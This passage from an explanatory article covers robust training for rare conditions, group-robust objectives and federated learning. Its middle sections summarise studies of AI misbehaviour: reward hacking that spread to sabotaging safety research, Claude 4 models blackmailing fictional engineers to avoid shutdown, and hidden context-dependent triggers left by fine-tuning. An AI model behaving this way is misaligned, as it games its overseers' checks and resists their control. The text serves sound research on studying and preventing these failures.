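| Strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| One pass | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

A model trained with the ordinary objective averages 97.3% accuracy but is wrong two times in five on one group. Raising this group's accuracy from 6.7% to 60% would add only about 0.6 points to the average.

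With the ordinary objective, longer training improved results on the worst group. After one pass, the model seems to have relied almost entirely on the background. Further training corrected its mistakes on the rare training images, largely by memorising them, since it got all of those images right but many similar new ones wrong. Stopping early is a common way to reduce memorising, but here it gave much poorer results on the worst group. Waterbirds is a clear case of overtraining on benign conditions, but the problem comes more from what the training optimises than from how long it lasts.

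Early stopping and strong penalties help when training uses the worst-group objective, because they keep the network from memorising every training image. A network that has memorised them all has a loss near zero on every group, which leaves the worst-group objective almost nothing to improve. On a set of celebrity faces, where the rare group was blond men, ordinary and worst-group training both gave a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% after full training. A network that can't memorise everything has to get some training images wrong, and the objective then determines which ones. With the strong penalty, ordinary training got only 35.7% of the worst group's training images right, while worst-group training got 97.5%.

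Accuracy also drops more between training images and new ones for small groups, so Sagawa and colleagues tried adding a constant divided by √(group size) to each group's loss. A constant of 2 adds 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds over land and 0.03 to the loss for landbirds over land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

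A simpler method is to sample all the groups equally often. After researchers tuned each method, equal sampling reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 91.4% for the worst-group objective and 63.7% for ordinary training. But on a language task, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training, apparently because it emphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

These results slightly overstate how well all the methods work. Researchers choose settings by testing on a separate validation set, and Sagawa and colleagues included far more of the rare combinations in theirs than in the training set. Their validation set has 1,199 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). With the training set's proportions, it would include only about 14 waterbirds over land, and one image would change that group's accuracy by seven points.

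### Equal test scores, different weaknesses

Waterbirds contains a deliberate shortcut, but models can differ on unusual inputs even without one, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training.

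All 50 copies scored about 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's standard score was a poor predictor of its score on altered images, and a copy that scored well on one kind of alteration often scored badly on another.

D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification to mean that the training procedure could produce many models with equally good test scores. They found the same problem in ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies behaved alike on photographs from the types of camera in the training data but differed more on photographs from a type not in that data. That comparison used only 287 photographs from the new type of camera, and the evidence for a similar result with skin conditions on different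 skin types was even weaker.

In a shared training run, two peers could therefore follow the declared procedure with different seeds, both pass a replay, and produce models with different weaknesses. An organiser could train several small models and keep the one that did best on the conditions that matter. Nobody is likely to train 50 copies of a model the size of Covenant-72B, so the organiser of a run that large would have to test its one model and fix the weaknesses it finds.

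### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

Safety training for language models has had a similar gap. Most of the training examples were conversations, but many models now also do agentic tasks, in which they use tools and act on their own. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which safety training covered only conversations.

Researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with automatic checks that a model could pass without solving the problem, and gave the models hints about how. The models learned to collect the reward this way, which is called reward hacking. They also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research.

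The researchers then gave the models standard safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced misbehaviour in chat tests to zero, but that up to 70% of it remained in agentic tests. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the training had worked.

The most effective remedy in the study was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the loopholes is acceptable in this case. The model still learned to exploit them, but it was less likely to generalise from this to other bad behaviour, which fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has started using the method to train its Claude models.

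Independent tests of inoculation prompting have given mixed results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. Learning to cheat made the model misbehave more widely, but inoculation prompting kept its behaviour close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit on the models they tried.

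Jose and Stastny also tested whether a developer could protect a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this view when questioned and defended it in debates. After it learned to cheat, however, its misbehaviour scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across several runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had neither the documents nor the inoculation prompt. The model's stated values were therefore a poor guide to how later training would affect it.

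### Bad behaviour that depends on the context

Dubiński and colleagues found that common remedies can hide misbehaviour instead of removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure computer code and 80% ordinary helpful chat. Training on insecure code alone makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The model trained on the mixture gave such answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt also asked for the answer as Python code.

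Following the insecure code with training on helpful chat worked better. After 10,000 chat examples, the rate with the code-like prompt was 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without that prompt.

Inoculation prompting also left a trigger. In one test, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When the same prompt later appeared with other questions, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Anthropic's models also learned from their own answers, which may partly explain Anthropic's better results. The group did not test reinforcement learning, so their figures don't show how often Anthropic's models would give misaligned answers when a training prompt reappeared.

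### Covering the missing cases

Anthropic had already seen this kind of gap in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers in tests where this would prevent their own shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, conclude that the main cause was missing coverage in the safety training, nearly all of which was chat without tools at the time. They tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes.

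| Extra training | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with good actions and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More scenarios with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about the same as the row above |

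The advice data is the most interesting because its ordinary conversations look little like the tests. Training on it also gave better results than training on test-like scenarios in a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training. KataGo similarly learned to resist recorded attacks and then lost to new variations.

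Kutasov and colleagues also added tool descriptions to existing chat exercises. None of the exercises required the tools, but the model's behaviour in the agentic tests improved faster. These are a company's results on its own models, and the researchers don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack.

Safety training in agentic tasks seems to last. In one experiment, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 84% of the gains survived later training for helpfulness. Getting safe behaviour to carry over to new tasks looks harder. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained systems including a simulated quadcopter and a language model doing customer-relations work. The systems learned to imitate safe and unsafe teachers about equally easily on the training tasks, but the safe teacher's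 behaviour carried over less well to new ones. More examples of the same few tasks may therefore not be enough to make systems behave safely on new tasks.

### Training for the peer with the highest loss

A shared run can treat each peer as a group and train for the one that the model serves worst. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019) assumes that the finished model will meet an unknown mixture of the peers' data, and prepares it for the worst mixture:

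choose the parameters that minimise the largest possible value of: sum over peers of (peer's weight × peer's loss)

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. If the organiser allows any such weights, the weighted sum of the losses is largest when the peer with the highest loss gets all the weight.

Suppose eight peers with sunny photographs each have a loss of 0.2 and two peers with snow each have a loss of 2.0. The average is 0.56, but the agnostic objective is 2.0, so training concentrates on snow until its loss is no longer the highest. Krum and the median instead tend to discard the snow peers' updates.

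The same rule gives a dishonest peer more influence. One peer among ten has 10% of the weight in an ordinary average, but under this rule it could get almost all the weight by having the highest loss. It could report a false loss or label its photographs at random. With ten categories, no model can get its average loss on new, randomly labelled photographs below ln 10, or about 2.3. The honest peers' losses would fall below that, so training would keep fitting the model to random labels.

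The organiser could cap each peer's weight at, say, 20%, but the cap would also limit the help that an honest snow peer gets. The organiser could also screen updates from high-loss peers, as the FUSE filter described earlier does.

Peers with little data cause another difficulty. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that the method's mathematical guarantee depends on the peer with the fewest examples, and a phone may have only a few hundred. The paper therefore pools many phones into larger groups. Pooling should also reduce the influence of a single dishonest peer, as long as the organiser can tell which group each phone belongs to.

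### Ditto: a separate model for each peer

*Ditto* (2020) avoids making one model suit everybody. The peers train a shared model, which can use any robust aggregation rule, and each peer also trains a personal model by minimising

loss on its own data + (λ ÷ 2) × squared distance from the shared model

The setting λ controls how closely the personal model follows the shared one. Suppose a snow peer's loss for some parameter is (parameter − 5)² and the shared model's value is 1. The personal model uses 5 when λ is 0, 3 when λ is 2, and a value close to 1 when λ is very large.

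A robust rule can then discard the snow peer's update, and that peer will still have a personal model that works in snow. A dishonest peer can corrupt its own personal model, but it can affect other peers only through the shared model. In the paper's tests, Ditto was about as accurate as other personalised methods or better, its accuracy varied slightly less between peers, and adding robust aggregation could improve it further.

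This suits hospitals that will each use a model on their own patients. It is less useful for a run like Covenant-72B, which produces one model for everyone to download. The shared model may still have learned nothing about snow, so a peer with only sunny photographs would get poor results when it first encounters snow.

### What each remedy costs

An organiser who wants the shared model itself to handle rare conditions can collect real examples, give existing ones more weight, simulate new ones or search the model for failures.

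| Remedy | Example of the cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Searching about a billion items to find 1,000 examples of a one-in-a-million condition | Nobody knows what to look for, or it has too many variations |
| Reweighting | Under 5% more training time, and 3.5 points of average accuracy on Waterbirds | The data has no examples, nobody has labelled the groups, or peers lie |
| Simulating | Generating 3 million to 85 million tokens in Anthropic's tests | The simulated cases are too unlike the real ones, or too like each other |
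| Searching | 0.13% to 14% of KataGo's training computation for each new attack | The search never tries the input that causes the failure |

Reweighting takes the fewest resources if the data already includes the rare condition, but it also magnifies errors. Sampling the four Waterbirds groups equally would use each picture of a waterbird over land about 21 times as often as ordinary training does. If an untrusted peer had supplied some of those 56 pictures with false labels, those labels would also count about 21 times as much. The organiser should therefore check rare examples especially carefully before giving them extra weight.

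The groups don't have to be perfect. On the celebrity faces, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for sex with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant labels. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the right groups and 37.8% under ordinary training. But the organiser still needs some idea of what the model might get wrong.

Simulation can supply examples that no peer has. The Waterbirds images are simulated by pasting cut-out birds onto backgrounds, so anyone with the cut-outs could paste a thousand more waterbirds onto forests. Artificial snow is almost as easy to add to a road photograph, but a model may learn to recognise the artificial flakes and still fail in a real snowstorm. Testing the model on a small set of real snow photographs kept out of training would reveal this failure.

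Searching is the only one of the four that can uncover a condition nobody has thought of. Anthropic does this by writing scenarios in which an AI agent's mistakes would plausibly cause harm, then running models through them with Petri, its open-source testing tool. But searching can easily miss a narrow trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Someone who had read the recipes might think to ask about fishing, but if peers keep their data private during training, only the peer that supplied the recipes could have read them.
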